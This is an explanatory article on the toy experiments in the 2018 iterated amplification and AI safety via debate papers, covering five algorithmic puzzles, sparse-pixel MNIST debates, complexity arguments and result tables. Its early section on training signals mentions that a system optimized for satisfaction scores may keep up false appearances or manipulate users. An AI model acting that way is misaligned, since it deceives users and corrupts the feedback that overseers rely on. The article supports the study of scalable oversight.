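# The toy experiments in the 2018 amplification and debate papers, and what they could show

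## The two proposals and why they were tested on small tasks

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI published both in 2018. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), published in May, proposed that two AI systems argue over a question while a person decides who wins. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), published in October, proposed that a person answer hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI system, and that the system then learn to imitate the result. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers. Although the debate paper came out first, Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better.

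Each paper also reports toy experiments, which are small, artificial tests where the experimenters know the right answers and have removed most real-world difficulties. The amplification team used five algorithmic puzzles. The debate team used handwritten digits, with a judge who saw only four or six pixels of each. People at OpenAI also informally played a game in which they debated whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog.

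### The missing training signal

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of its performance that it can learn from. For a game of Go, a program can provide this by counting the score. For image recognition, people can provide it by labeling examples. When people cannot do a task themselves, they can often still judge how well it was done. For example, a viewer can rate a robot's backflip without being able to steer the robot through it.

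The usual methods do not work for harder tasks. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of making economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these things or take in enough of the situation to rate someone else's attempt. Waiting for results is possible in principle, but someone learning from the long-term health of transit systems gets each new data point after a ten-year delay.

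When a training signal for what people want is unavailable, a common substitute is a proxy, such as user satisfaction, that is easy to measure and usually goes along with it. But a system optimized hard enough for satisfaction scores may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Both papers present the shortage of training signals as a safety problem because of this risk.

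### Amplification

The supervisor, H, receives a question, thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help, and asks it to a copy of X, the model in training. H repeats this a fixed number of times, then answers the original question. Splitting a question into easier ones and combining their answers is called decomposition. X then learns, through ordinary supervised learning, to directly give the answer that H and the copies of X reached together. To reduce the amount of work H has to do, a second model, H′, learns to imitate H's part and produces the training examples for X.

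At first X answers at random, so it gives H no useful help. X then learns to answer the simple questions that H can answer alone. H can now rely on X for those and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H. The tree of subquestions is used only to make training data, so X gives its answers directly.

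*Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, OpenAI's announcement of October 22, 2018, uses the example of defending a network of servers and routers. A person could split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Repeated splitting ends in questions such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. For the method to work, people must be able to break up a task they cannot do themselves, and they must be able to do the smallest pieces.

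The first is more doubtful, but it doesn't require the split to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy alone, X can still learn from them.

Only this process defines a good answer. When H compares two transit designs, the choice depends on how H weighs costs against benefits and which risks H will accept. X has to learn those values from how H combines the subanswers, while also learning the skill.

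### Debate

An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but it may allege flaws that aren't real. Someone then has to rebut them, and the rebuttals may also be wrong. Irving and colleagues turned this regress into a game. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, who knows less or reasons less well than the debaters, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as the Go program AlphaZero did. After training, a user can take the opening answer without running a debate.

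The paper's everyday example is choosing a vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

This debate omits the beaches and the Alaskan summer by design. A good debater would have raised either point if it would have won the argument, so one line of argument between two strong players is evidence about all the lines they did not take. Similarly, a novice who watches two professionals play one game of Go can guess who is stronger from the final score. For the same reason, debaters may not change their answers midway. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii after hearing Bob's case for Bali, she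 should lose, because Bali was good enough to beat her original answer.

The debate proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. The claim would be false if the judge believed whatever sounded pleasant.

In both methods, AI systems help a person with a question that is too big to handle all at once by dealing with parts of it. Under amplification, a person has to think of useful subquestions, and each one goes to a separate copy of X that has no side to defend. In a debate, the agent who answers defends its answer, and an opponent with an incentive to find the weak point chooses which part to challenge. Irving and colleagues count it as an advantage of debate that the opponent makes this choice, since people may not be able to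 find the right subquestion themselves.

### The promise in theory

Irving and colleagues stated their hopes in terms of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any question in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single system's answer can settle only questions in the class NP, which specialists believe is much smaller.

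"Quick" and "moderate" have an exact meaning here: the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Write $J$ for the judge's quick check and $q$ for the question. A judge who works alone computes $J(q)$, and the problems within reach form the class P. If one agent may supply a solution $x$ for the judge to check, the condition for a yes becomes $\exists x.\, J(q,x)$, and the class is NP. Add an opponent's reply $y$ and it becomes

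$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; J(q,x,y).$$

Alice wins if she has an opening move $x$ that passes the judge's check whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the class of questions debate can answer is PSPACE. Amplification reaches the same class with a moderately deep tree of subquestions.

The paper's prime-counting example shows how this works. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below $2^{100}$. Alice states the total and also the total for the lower half of the range, which fixes the total for the upper half. If her overall total is false, the total for at least one half must be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it in two, Bob points again, and after a hundred halvings they disagree about one number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is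 prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

Nobody has proved how much larger PSPACE is, or even that P is smaller than NP, the next class in this hierarchy. In November 2026, Aaronson put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96% (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

The bigger reservation comes from Irving and colleagues themselves, who write that "these complexity class arguments are analogies only." Their theorem assumes a limited judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. Theorists have since loosened the demand on the debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, objected that the original scheme requires the honest side to simulate an exponential number of steps, and designed rules under which a polynomial number is enough. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues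 (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, showed that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In that proof, one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a single alleged error, and the judge checks that one place.

These are real improvements, but they still assume that the judge is a program that makes no mistakes. A theorem about programs can't settle whether a person, who may be tired or opinionated, can do the same job. In 2018, "AI safety via debate" left that question to experiment.

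### Why the authors used stand-ins

The obvious way to test debate or amplification would be to have people use it to supervise an AI system that outperforms them at some open-ended task, and check whether they end up with the right answers. Nobody could do this in 2018, because although Go programs beat the best human players, most AI systems were worse than people at most tasks.

The systems also could not argue in natural language. OpenAI's announcement of May 3, 2018, *AI safety via debate*, called the language modeling of the day "insufficient for this task." In February 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) still placed debates in natural language well beyond existing AI. Language models can now do this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.5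 argued both sides of questions about science and technology, and members of the public acted as judges.

Another difficulty remains even as models improve. Both methods are meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, but to test whether a method works, an experimenter needs ground truth, the correct answers to score the results against. Irving and Askell observe that if those answers are available, one could train a model on them directly instead of using debate. Any task that can be clearly scored therefore does not need the method. Their solution is to use questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the judge does not.

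They add further conditions for a useful stand-in. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater wins just because the other answer is easy to reject. The full argument has to be too long to fit into the debate. The judge also needs some fact to check, because two people cannot usefully debate a coin flip that the judge will never see.

In the amplification experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with H, a short program that can always split the question. The puzzles have known solutions "which we pretend we don't know," as OpenAI put it, so the team could score X against the correct answers without using them in training. OpenAI explained that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype, and that it preferred to put off the complications of involving a real person. Christiano and colleagues concede that such experiments can't show whether people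 can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

"AI safety via debate" is about agents that think better than the judge. The researchers had no such agents, so they used agents that know more than the judge ("we replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'"). The debaters see a whole picture and the judge sees almost none of it. The picture stands for a body of information too large for a person to take in, and each pixel that a debater reveals stands for one point in an argument.

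That swap needs care because debaters can have one kind of advantage over the judge without the other. An information gap exists when the debaters see facts that the judge cannot, such as what is in a photograph, and one well-chosen detail may close it. A reasoning gap exists when the judge has the same facts but cannot work out what follows from them. Someone given a complete proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics they never studied, faces this second problem, and more pages will not help. Later researchers treat the two gaps as separate conditions. Carro and colleagues, for instance, gave their debaters no privileged access to the right answers and relied on the debating model being more capable than its judges.

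OpenAI called the debate experiments "quite preliminary" and described amplification as an idea in its very early stages, but both teams thought the results would be informative. The amplification tests used a program that always splits the question correctly, which makes it an unusually good supervisor. The debate tests made judging hard by hiding most of a picture, which is an unusually simple kind of difficulty. It is therefore unclear what success in these tests would show about a person supervising a system that really does think better than they do.

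## Amplification on five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small puzzles typical of a first course on algorithms. In each one, X receives a context, which is a set of 8 to 128 short facts, and answers questions about it. For example, the facts might be the connections in a network, and a question might be how far one point is from another.

H, the program that stands in for a human supervisor, never sees the whole context. It can look up isolated facts by asking "primitive questions", which always get the correct answer, but it has to ask X about anything larger. This restriction imitates a problem human supervisors would often have. Someone who wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document may be unable to take it all in, but can still check one detail at a time.

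### The tasks

At full size, the five tasks look like this:

| Task | Context | Questions | What H can look up | How H splits a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation $\sigma$ of 64 elements | What is $\sigma^k(x)$, for $k$ from 2 to 63? | $\sigma(x)$ | Apply half the power twice, with one extra step if $k$ is odd |
| Sequential assignments | A table $f$ that turns two numbers from 1 to 8 into one, and definitions of 64 variables | What is the value of $x$? | The definition of a variable; one entry of $f$ | Look up $x := f(y,z)$, ask for $y$ and $z$, then look up the result in $f$ |
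| Wildcard search | A function $f$ that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six bits | What is the sum of $f$ over all strings that match `0**1*0`? | $f$ for one string | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two sums |
| Shortest path | A directed graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges | How far is it from $x$ to $y$? What is the first vertex on the way? | A random neighbor of $x$; whether an edge runs from $x$ to $y$ | Find the first vertex on the way, ask for its distance to $y$, and add 1 |
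| Union find | 64 vertices in 8 separate trees, each with one labeled vertex | What label does the tree containing $x$ have? Which vertex lies on the way to it? How far is it? | A random neighbor of $x$; whether two vertices are connected; the label of $x$, if it has one | Find a vertex on the way to the label, then ask for the label of that vertex's tree |

A permutation sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, and never sends two elements to the same one. The power $\sigma^k(x)$ is the result of applying the permutation $k$ times, starting from $x$. Sequential assignments work like a spreadsheet in which eight cells hold random numbers and each later cell combines two random earlier ones. In wildcard search, an asterisk matches either bit, so a pattern with three asterisks matches eight strings and a pattern with six matches all 64 strings.

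The table simplifies what H does for shortest path and union find. To find the distance from $x$ to $y$, H first checks for a direct edge. If there is one, the answer is 1. Otherwise H asks X for the first vertex on the way to $y$, checks that an edge leads there from $x$, asks X how far that vertex is from $y$, and adds 1. If the check fails, H returns a question mark, which in all five tasks signals an inconsistent or inconclusive result.

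H's method for finding the first vertex is odder, because it begins by asking X the very same question. H then obtains a second candidate, either by asking X again or by looking up a random neighbor of $x$. If only one candidate is next to $x$, H returns that one, and if neither is, H returns a random neighbor. If both are, H asks X how far each is from the destination and picks the closer. (The paper has H measure the distance to the first candidate instead, presumably a slip.)

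This would never finish if it were run as an ordinary program, because its first step repeats the question. It works as a training rule because H only has to improve slightly on X's current guess. An untrained X names vertices at random, so H mostly returns random neighbors, and X learns to name neighbors. Once X can also identify which vertices are one step from the destination, H can make a sensible choice between two neighbors, and X learns from the better choices.

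*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes the tasks as dynamic programming, where a problem breaks into smaller instances of the same problem. This description fits permutation powering exactly and shortest path more loosely. The paper also notes that the team trained a fresh model for each task, so no single X had to handle several kinds of decomposition.

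### The thirteenth power of a permutation

Permutation powering is the easiest task to follow by hand. H uses two rules, one for even powers and one for odd powers:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

Suppose the context is a permutation of eight elements that form two loops, 1→4→7→2→5→1 and 3→6→8→3, and the question is $\sigma^{13}(1)$. Since 13 = 6 + 6 + 1, H first asks X for $\sigma^6(1)$, and a well-trained X answers 4. H then asks for $\sigma^6(4)$, and X answers 7. H looks up $\sigma(7)$ and returns 2. This is correct because the first ten steps make two full circuits of the loop, and the other three lead from 1 to 4, then 7, then 2.

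Without X, H would have to keep splitting. Each sixth power becomes two third powers. Each third power becomes two first powers and an extra step, all of which H can look up. The exponent therefore goes from 13 to 6, then 3, then 1, which looks like a great saving over 13 separate steps. To see why it isn't, write $L(k)$ for the number of lookups that the full recursion needs. Then $L(1)=1$, and

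$$L(2k)=2L(k), \qquad L(2k+1)=2L(k)+1.$$

This gives $L(3)=3$, $L(6)=6$ and $L(13)=13$. In general $L(k)=k$, so the recursion makes as many lookups as walking one step at a time. Each halving of the remaining distance doubles the number of places from which H has to measure it.

Wildcard search has the same problem. Each asterisk doubles the number of strings to look up, just as each extra binary digit in the exponent doubles the work, so a pattern with six asterisks takes 64 lookups. OpenAI was describing this kind of growth when it wrote that piecing the answers together by hand would take exponential effort.

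Amplification runs only one level of the tree to produce each training example. For the thirteenth power, H asks two subquestions and makes one lookup. X answers both subquestions directly, then learns to answer the thirteenth-power question directly too.

X can skip the intermediate steps because it is a version of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A Transformer processes all the facts in its context in parallel, and each layer can combine information from different facts. Suppose that after one layer, the entry for each element contains its destination after one step. If 1 goes to 4, the next layer can combine the entries for 1 and 4 to get the destination of 1 after two steps. The next two layers can extend this to four steps and then eight. Because 13 is 8 + 4 + 1, a few doublings are enough.

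*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a Transformer can follow a chain of $k$ pointers with $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers, or seven layers for a chain of 63. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure, $\log_2 k + 1$, for a task that alternates $k$ permutations given in the context with $k$ that the network must memorize. X has nine layers. These proofs cover slightly different tasks and show only that suitable weights exist, so X may have found another method. Christiano and colleagues expected that X's procedure would generally not mirror H's.

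Evans and colleagues point out that a network cannot in general compress an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call, and that a small network may fail even to multiply large integers in one call. They also observe that partial compression can be valuable. For example, AlphaZero's network does not play Go perfectly, but it plays impressively by human standards.

### The training loop

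Four processes run in parallel:

1. The system draws a question at random, H answers it with X's help, and the system stores the whole transcript.
2. H′ trains on these transcripts. It learns to predict which subquestions H will ask and what final answer H will give.
3. The system draws many more questions, and H′ answers them in H's place, again with X's help. This produces pairs of questions and answers.
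4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning, as if the answers were correct.

H′ sees only the questions and answers of the exchange, never the full context, and its job is fairly easy. In permutation powering, the exponent appears in binary, so H′ can halve it and round down by dropping the last digit. For example, 13 (1101) becomes 6 (110), which becomes 3 (11). H′ also has to copy the first subanswer into the second subquestion and add a step when the dropped digit is 1. None of this requires knowing anything about the particular permutation.

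H′ has to keep learning throughout the run because the answers it receives from X keep changing. In the shortest path task, for example, H responds differently to a vertex adjacent to $x$ than to one that isn't, and X proposes more adjacent vertices as it improves.

The loop never compares X's answers with the correct ones. Correct information enters only through the lookups and reaches harder questions only through the way H combines answers.

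X also learns to answer only the kinds of questions the system draws. If every question were about a thirteenth power, X would never practice sixth powers, and H would get no useful help in computing the thirteenth. The team therefore chose the distribution of questions so that every subquestion would also be drawn reasonably often as a question.

For this purpose, the team first drew the number of binary digits in the exponent. A fifth of the questions therefore have an exponent of 2 or 3, which H can handle by lookup alone, and another fifth fall in each of the ranges 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. If the team had drawn exponents evenly from 2 to 63, only about 3% would have been 2 or 3, and just over half would have been 32 or more. For wildcard search, the team similarly drew the number of asterisks first, from one to six.

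### The network and the curriculum

X uses six layers to process the context and three more to answer a question about it. The facts have no meaningful order, so X doesn't receive the position information that a Transformer normally does. Questions about the same context can't influence one another. X produces its answer one symbol at a time and may copy symbols from the context.

Processing the context takes most of the computation, so the system does it once and reuses the result for many questions. By the end of training, each context came with 64 or 128 questions, and X trained on 50 contexts at a time. The system also reuses the result when H′ sends X several subquestions about one context. Reusing results in these two ways made training about ten times faster.

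Each task's contexts have a size, such as the number of elements in the permutation or vertices in the graph, which starts at 8 and rises to 64 during training. The size increases whenever X correctly predicts at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Question marks don't count toward this figure, because predicting them is easy and isn't evidence that X has learned the task. Half of the new contexts have the largest size reached so far, and the rest are usually smaller, so X keeps training on easier cases.

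In the amplification runs, the 85% threshold measures agreement with the answers that H′ and X produced together, not with the truth, so the schedule gives X no hidden access to the correct answers.

Ordinary supervised learning also needed a curriculum to learn these tasks in a reasonable time, even with correct labels, so the need isn't specific to amplification. Wang and colleagues later proved something similar for their permutation task. If the training data contains only the longest chains, a broad class of learning methods that serves as a model of gradient descent needs data or computing time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If the data also includes shorter chains, the amount needed grows only polynomially, whether the shorter chains come first or are mixed in with the long ones. Their proof that learning from only the longest chains is hard relies on permutations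 that the network must memorize. Permutation powering has no such permutations, so the proof supports the 2018 team's experience only by analogy.

X learns from answers that it helped to produce, so if it suddenly got worse, its training data could immediately get worse too. As another precaution, H′ therefore consults a smoothed copy of X, whose weights are a running average over roughly the last 1,000 training batches. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable without slowing it much. Reinforcement learning programs often do something similar, using a slowly changing copy of the network to supply the targets that the main network learns from.

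### Results

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with supervised learning on correct answers to questions of every difficulty. Under amplification, X received only answers that H′ had assembled from lookups and X's own earlier answers. The researchers scored both methods on new contexts, a third at size 8, a third at size 64 and the rest in between.

Amplification learned all five tasks, with what the team calls "at worst a modest slowdown" in the number of training steps. OpenAI described the goal as matching the baseline, supervised learning, with less information. It was not obvious in advance that this would work, because X was learning from a target that kept changing and that no outside measure corrected.

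Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question. H′ and X each run 3 to 10 times to produce one answer. X then trains on the resulting question-answer pair about ten times before the system discards it, so producing a pair takes roughly as much computation as training on it. Data generation ran on a parallel machine, and both methods finished in the same amount of real time.

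The largest difference was in how much the supervisor had to provide. The baseline needed tens of millions of labeled examples per task. Amplification needed the following number of calls to H:

| Task | Calls to H |
|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

Even for shortest path, that is at least 400 times fewer calls than labels. The reduction comes from H′, which learns H's simple routine and then applies it as often as necessary. X itself needed at least as much data as the baseline and slightly more training steps, but its examples came from H′ and X rather than from an outside expert.

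In these puzzles, a program produces the labels and answers the calls to H, so both are easy to get. If people had to supply them, nobody could pay experts to label tens of millions of hard questions, but a few thousand demonstrations of how to split a question would be affordable. The team warns that realistic tasks would need many more demonstrations, and that imitating H might then require a good language model. They still expect decompositions to be easier to learn than whole tasks, because splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it alone.

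### How X follows the amplified system

The team also tracked accuracy in permutation powering separately for each depth of recursion. Squares and cubes are the shallowest level, and powers from 32 to 63 are the deepest. Write $A_d$ for the accuracy of the amplified system, meaning H′ working with X, on questions at depth $d$, and $X_d$ for the accuracy of X alone. The curves showed a consistent order:

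$$A_d > X_d > A_{d+1} > X_{d+1}.$$

X is less accurate than the amplified system at the same depth because X is learning to imitate it. The amplified system is slightly less accurate at each depth than X is one level shallower, because it needs several correct answers from X to answer one harder question. For example, computing a thirteenth power requires two sixth powers. If X were right 95% of the time on sixth powers and its errors were independent, it would get both right only about 90% of the time.

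At the shallowest level, the amplified system quickly reaches almost perfect accuracy, since it can square or cube a permutation without X. X then learns these powers, which raises the amplified system's accuracy on fourth to seventh powers, and X learns those in turn. This repeats at each deeper level up to the highest powers. The curves are also sawtoothed, because accuracy drops each time the curriculum introduces larger permutations and then recovers.

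### Expert Iteration and the missing reward

Amplification closely resembles an earlier method called Expert Iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) developed the method and tested it on the board game Hex. It pairs a slow expert with a fast apprentice. The expert is a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations before choosing a move. The apprentice is a neural network that learns to predict the expert's choice without any search. The expert then uses these predictions to concentrate on promising moves, which makes it stronger and gives the apprentice better moves to imitate in the next round.

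A search guided by the apprentice, a trained network, won 97% of its games against the same search without the network. The network made each search take twice as long, but doubling the length of an unguided search raised its win rate to only 56%.

In amplification, H and several copies of X take the place of the tree search, and X alone takes the place of the apprentice. Amplification lacks an external reward. In Hex, the rules determine who has won, even when both players are bad, and after each simulated game the search passes the result back to the moves that led there. Christiano and colleagues present the missing reward as the key difference, and claim as their contribution that a similar training process can work when only the splitting and recombining of questions defines the task.

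The lack of a reward was also a reason to run the experiments. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Paul Christiano agreed with a reader that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learns much as Expert Iteration does, is "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

The five tasks have a different source of grounding, the lookups. In permutation powering, H can work out any second or third power from lookups alone. If X learns those perfectly, H can correctly compute the powers from 4 to 7, then those from 8 to 15, and so on up to 63. The looked-up facts and the correct rule for combining them determine every other answer, so the top-level answers don't need to be scored.

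Later work has tried to do without both the reward and the decomposition. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained small Transformers on correct answers to easy problems. They then had each model answer slightly harder problems, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process. This relies on the model to generalize slightly beyond what it has learned, whereas amplification relies on H to build the harder answer from easier ones.

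A model that began by adding numbers of up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order, reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits. So on some algorithmic tasks, a model can progress to harder problems without anyone showing it how to split them. Multiplication and finding the shortest path through a maze were more difficult, and errors accumulated until Lee and colleagues filtered the model's answers, for example by keeping only those that a majority of models agreed on. H's program for shortest path also has a simple filter, which rejects any proposed first vertex that is not next to the starting point.

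## Debate over handwritten digits with four or six visible pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits used to test image-recognition programs. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with white pen strokes on black. Good networks given the whole image misclassify fewer than one in a hundred. The judge in the debate game receives only four or six of the 784 pixels.

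Both debaters see the full image. The honest debater argues for the true digit, and the liar argues for a wrong one. They name their digits at the start, then take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has seen four or six. They may reveal only nonzero pixels, meaning those with some white. The judge then compares only its scores for the two named digits, and the higher score wins. Debaters can't misreport a pixel, but they can pick pixels that give a false impression.

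In the announcement, Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a 5 that the liar, Alice, claims is a 6. Alice reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 6 would also have. Bob, who is honest, reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have nothing, and the judge picks 5.

### A judge trained on random pixels

The judge is a small convolutional neural network, which scans an image for local patterns. Its design comes from a beginner's tutorial for the machine-learning software TensorFlow. *TensorFlow Layers*, an edition of the tutorial for the R programming language, describes two layers that apply 32 and 64 small filters, a layer of 1,024 artificial neurons, and ten outputs. Each output is a logit, a raw score for one digit.

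Irving and colleagues changed only the input. The judge receives one grid that marks which pixels are visible and another that gives their brightness, with zeros everywhere else. (As long as debaters can reveal only nonzero pixels, the first grid adds nothing, because the second already shows where they are.)

"AI Safety via Debate" describes training one judge for the six-pixel version of the game and another for the four-pixel version. Each judge learned to name the digit from that number of nonzero pixels, picked at random for every training example. The six-pixel judge reached 59.4% accuracy and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for blind guessing.

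After that, the judge was frozen and learned nothing from the debates. Irving and colleagues thought that training the judge and debaters together would be a particularly bad test, because correcting the judge's verdicts during the game requires knowing the true answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. They took the idea of training the judge in advance from *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017), which studied a teacher network that picks examples for a student network. When the two learned together, the teacher's examples worked well but usually made no sense to people. A judge and debaters that learned together might likewise settle on a private code, in which a certain pixel means "7".

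### Debaters that search instead of learning

Both debaters were untrained programs that used Monte Carlo tree search and could query the judge any number of times.

On each turn, the program ran 10,000 rollouts, or trial continuations. Each rollout started from the pixels already visible and added more for both sides in turn until the limit, and then the judge scored the result. The program tracked the results and ran more trials on promising pixels. It then revealed the pixel it had tried most often.

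To keep the search from fixing on an early favorite, each candidate pixel gets a bonus for being underexplored:

$$U(s,a)=c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $s$ is the current position, $a$ is a candidate pixel, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. $P$ is 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels, and $c$ is 1. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries $a$ and grows slowly as it tries other pixels. Irving and colleagues write that the search maximizes this bonus, but maximizing the bonus alone would make the search try every pixel equally often. The program presumably also added each pixel's average result so far, as AlphaGo Zero's search does.

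Even a digit with only 100 nonzero pixels allows about 860 billion sequences of six moves, so a search with 10,000 rollouts covers almost none of them on the first turn. On the last turn only 95 pixels are left, and the search can try each one about a hundred times.

Irving and colleagues nevertheless interpreted the results as an upper limit on how well trained debaters could do. A trained debater would have to predict which pixels would work on images it had not seen in training, and it would sometimes be wrong. The search avoids these errors because it tests its moves against the real judge on the image under debate. The judge can still make mistakes on unfamiliar images.

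This is reasonable, although the search still plays imperfectly. It also means that the experiment addresses only one of the two questions Irving and colleagues set for experiments on debate, which is whether near-optimal play favors honesty. It doesn't test whether practical machine learning can find such play. With a human judge, a debater also could not try out 10,000 possible endings on the judge before each statement.

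### Results

The paper reports how often the honest player won on the 10,000 test images. The column without precommitment comes from a harder version of the game, in which the liar does not have to name a digit in advance.

| Visible pixels | First to move | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
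| 4 | Liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean of both | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean of both | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The headline result compares the judge's accuracy on random pixels with the mean win rate under precommitment. These are 59.4% and 88.9% with six pixels, and 48.2% and 85.2% with four. The test set is large enough that the sampling error in each figure is well under one percentage point.

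The honest player's win rate was higher than the judge's accuracy on random pixels in every row, even though an opponent chose half the pixels. With four pixels, no precommitment and the honest player moving first, the margin was only 2.8 points, and the honest player won 51.0% of the time.

Pixels chosen in a debate are better evidence than pixels chosen at random, even though a liar picks half of them. The announcement's intuition is that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than pixels that make a convincing case for a lie. Random selection mostly turns up pixels that don't settle much. An honest player can look for the few that do, while a liar who looks just as hard is less likely to find convincing ones.

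### Why the liar has to name the lie

Without precommitment, the judge picks the digit with the highest of its ten scores, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. The liar can therefore start by showing pixels that suggest a 6. Once the honest player has shown ink in the top right corner, the liar can switch to pixels that suggest an 8, which also has ink there.

Write $t$ for the true digit, $m$ for the pixels visible at the end, and $z_c(m)$ for the judge's score for digit $c$. To win without precommitment, the honest player needs a single plan that, whatever the liar does, ends with

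$$z_t(m)>z_\ell(m)\quad\text{for all nine wrong digits } \ell.$$

With precommitment, the honest player learns $\ell$ before the first move. It can use a different plan against each lie, and each plan only has to put $t$ ahead of that one digit. Any plan that wins without precommitment would also win against each of the nine lies, so precommitment cannot hurt the honest player if both sides play perfectly. It may also help, because nine separate winning plans may not combine into one.

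In the experiment, it raised the honest player's mean win rate by 14.5 points with six pixels and by 25.5 with four. The larger gain with four makes sense, since the honest player then has just two pixels of its own. Two pixels may be enough to rule out a 6, but they will seldom rule out every wrong digit at once.

Irving and colleagues think the version with precommitment reflects how debate is meant to work, and they include the version without it for illustration. The same rule makes Alice lose the vacation debate if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii. They also take the result as a small demonstration of why short debates can be powerful in theory, since a debater who must declare a position leaves fewer arguments for the opponent to cover.

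### Nine games for each image

A liar who has to commit to a wrong digit will choose the most promising one. The experimenters ran a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits instead of programming that choice, and counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of the nine games.

This is slightly unfair to the honest player because the search is partly random. Suppose the honest player has a winning plan against every lie but the search misses it in 2% of games. If the misses are independent, the honest player will win all nine games only about 83% of the time, and the liar will get credit for the search's random misses.

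To reduce this effect, Irving and colleagues played three games against each lie, with different random choices in the search, and averaged the results before choosing the liar's best digit. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate is 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four, each a little over one percentage point below the headline figure. The repeated games also make the experiment require a lot of computation for such a small game. Nine lies, three repeats and both orders of play make 54 games per image, or roughly 32 billion rollouts for the six-pixel test.

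### The advantage of moving second

The honest player won more often when the liar moved first. The difference was about three percentage points with precommitment, for both pixel counts. Without precommitment, it was 14 points with six pixels and 17 with four.

Irving and colleagues explain why moving second can't be a disadvantage under perfect play. Suppose the honest player can always win by moving first. If it has to move second, it can ignore the liar's opening and reveal the pixel it would have started with. On its next turn it responds to the liar's opening, and it stays one move behind for the rest of the game. The judge sees only the final set of pixels, not their order or who revealed them, so the honest player still wins. If the liar reveals the pixel the honest player was about to use, the honest player can reveal any other pixel and treat it as the liar's move. The same argument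 works for the liar.

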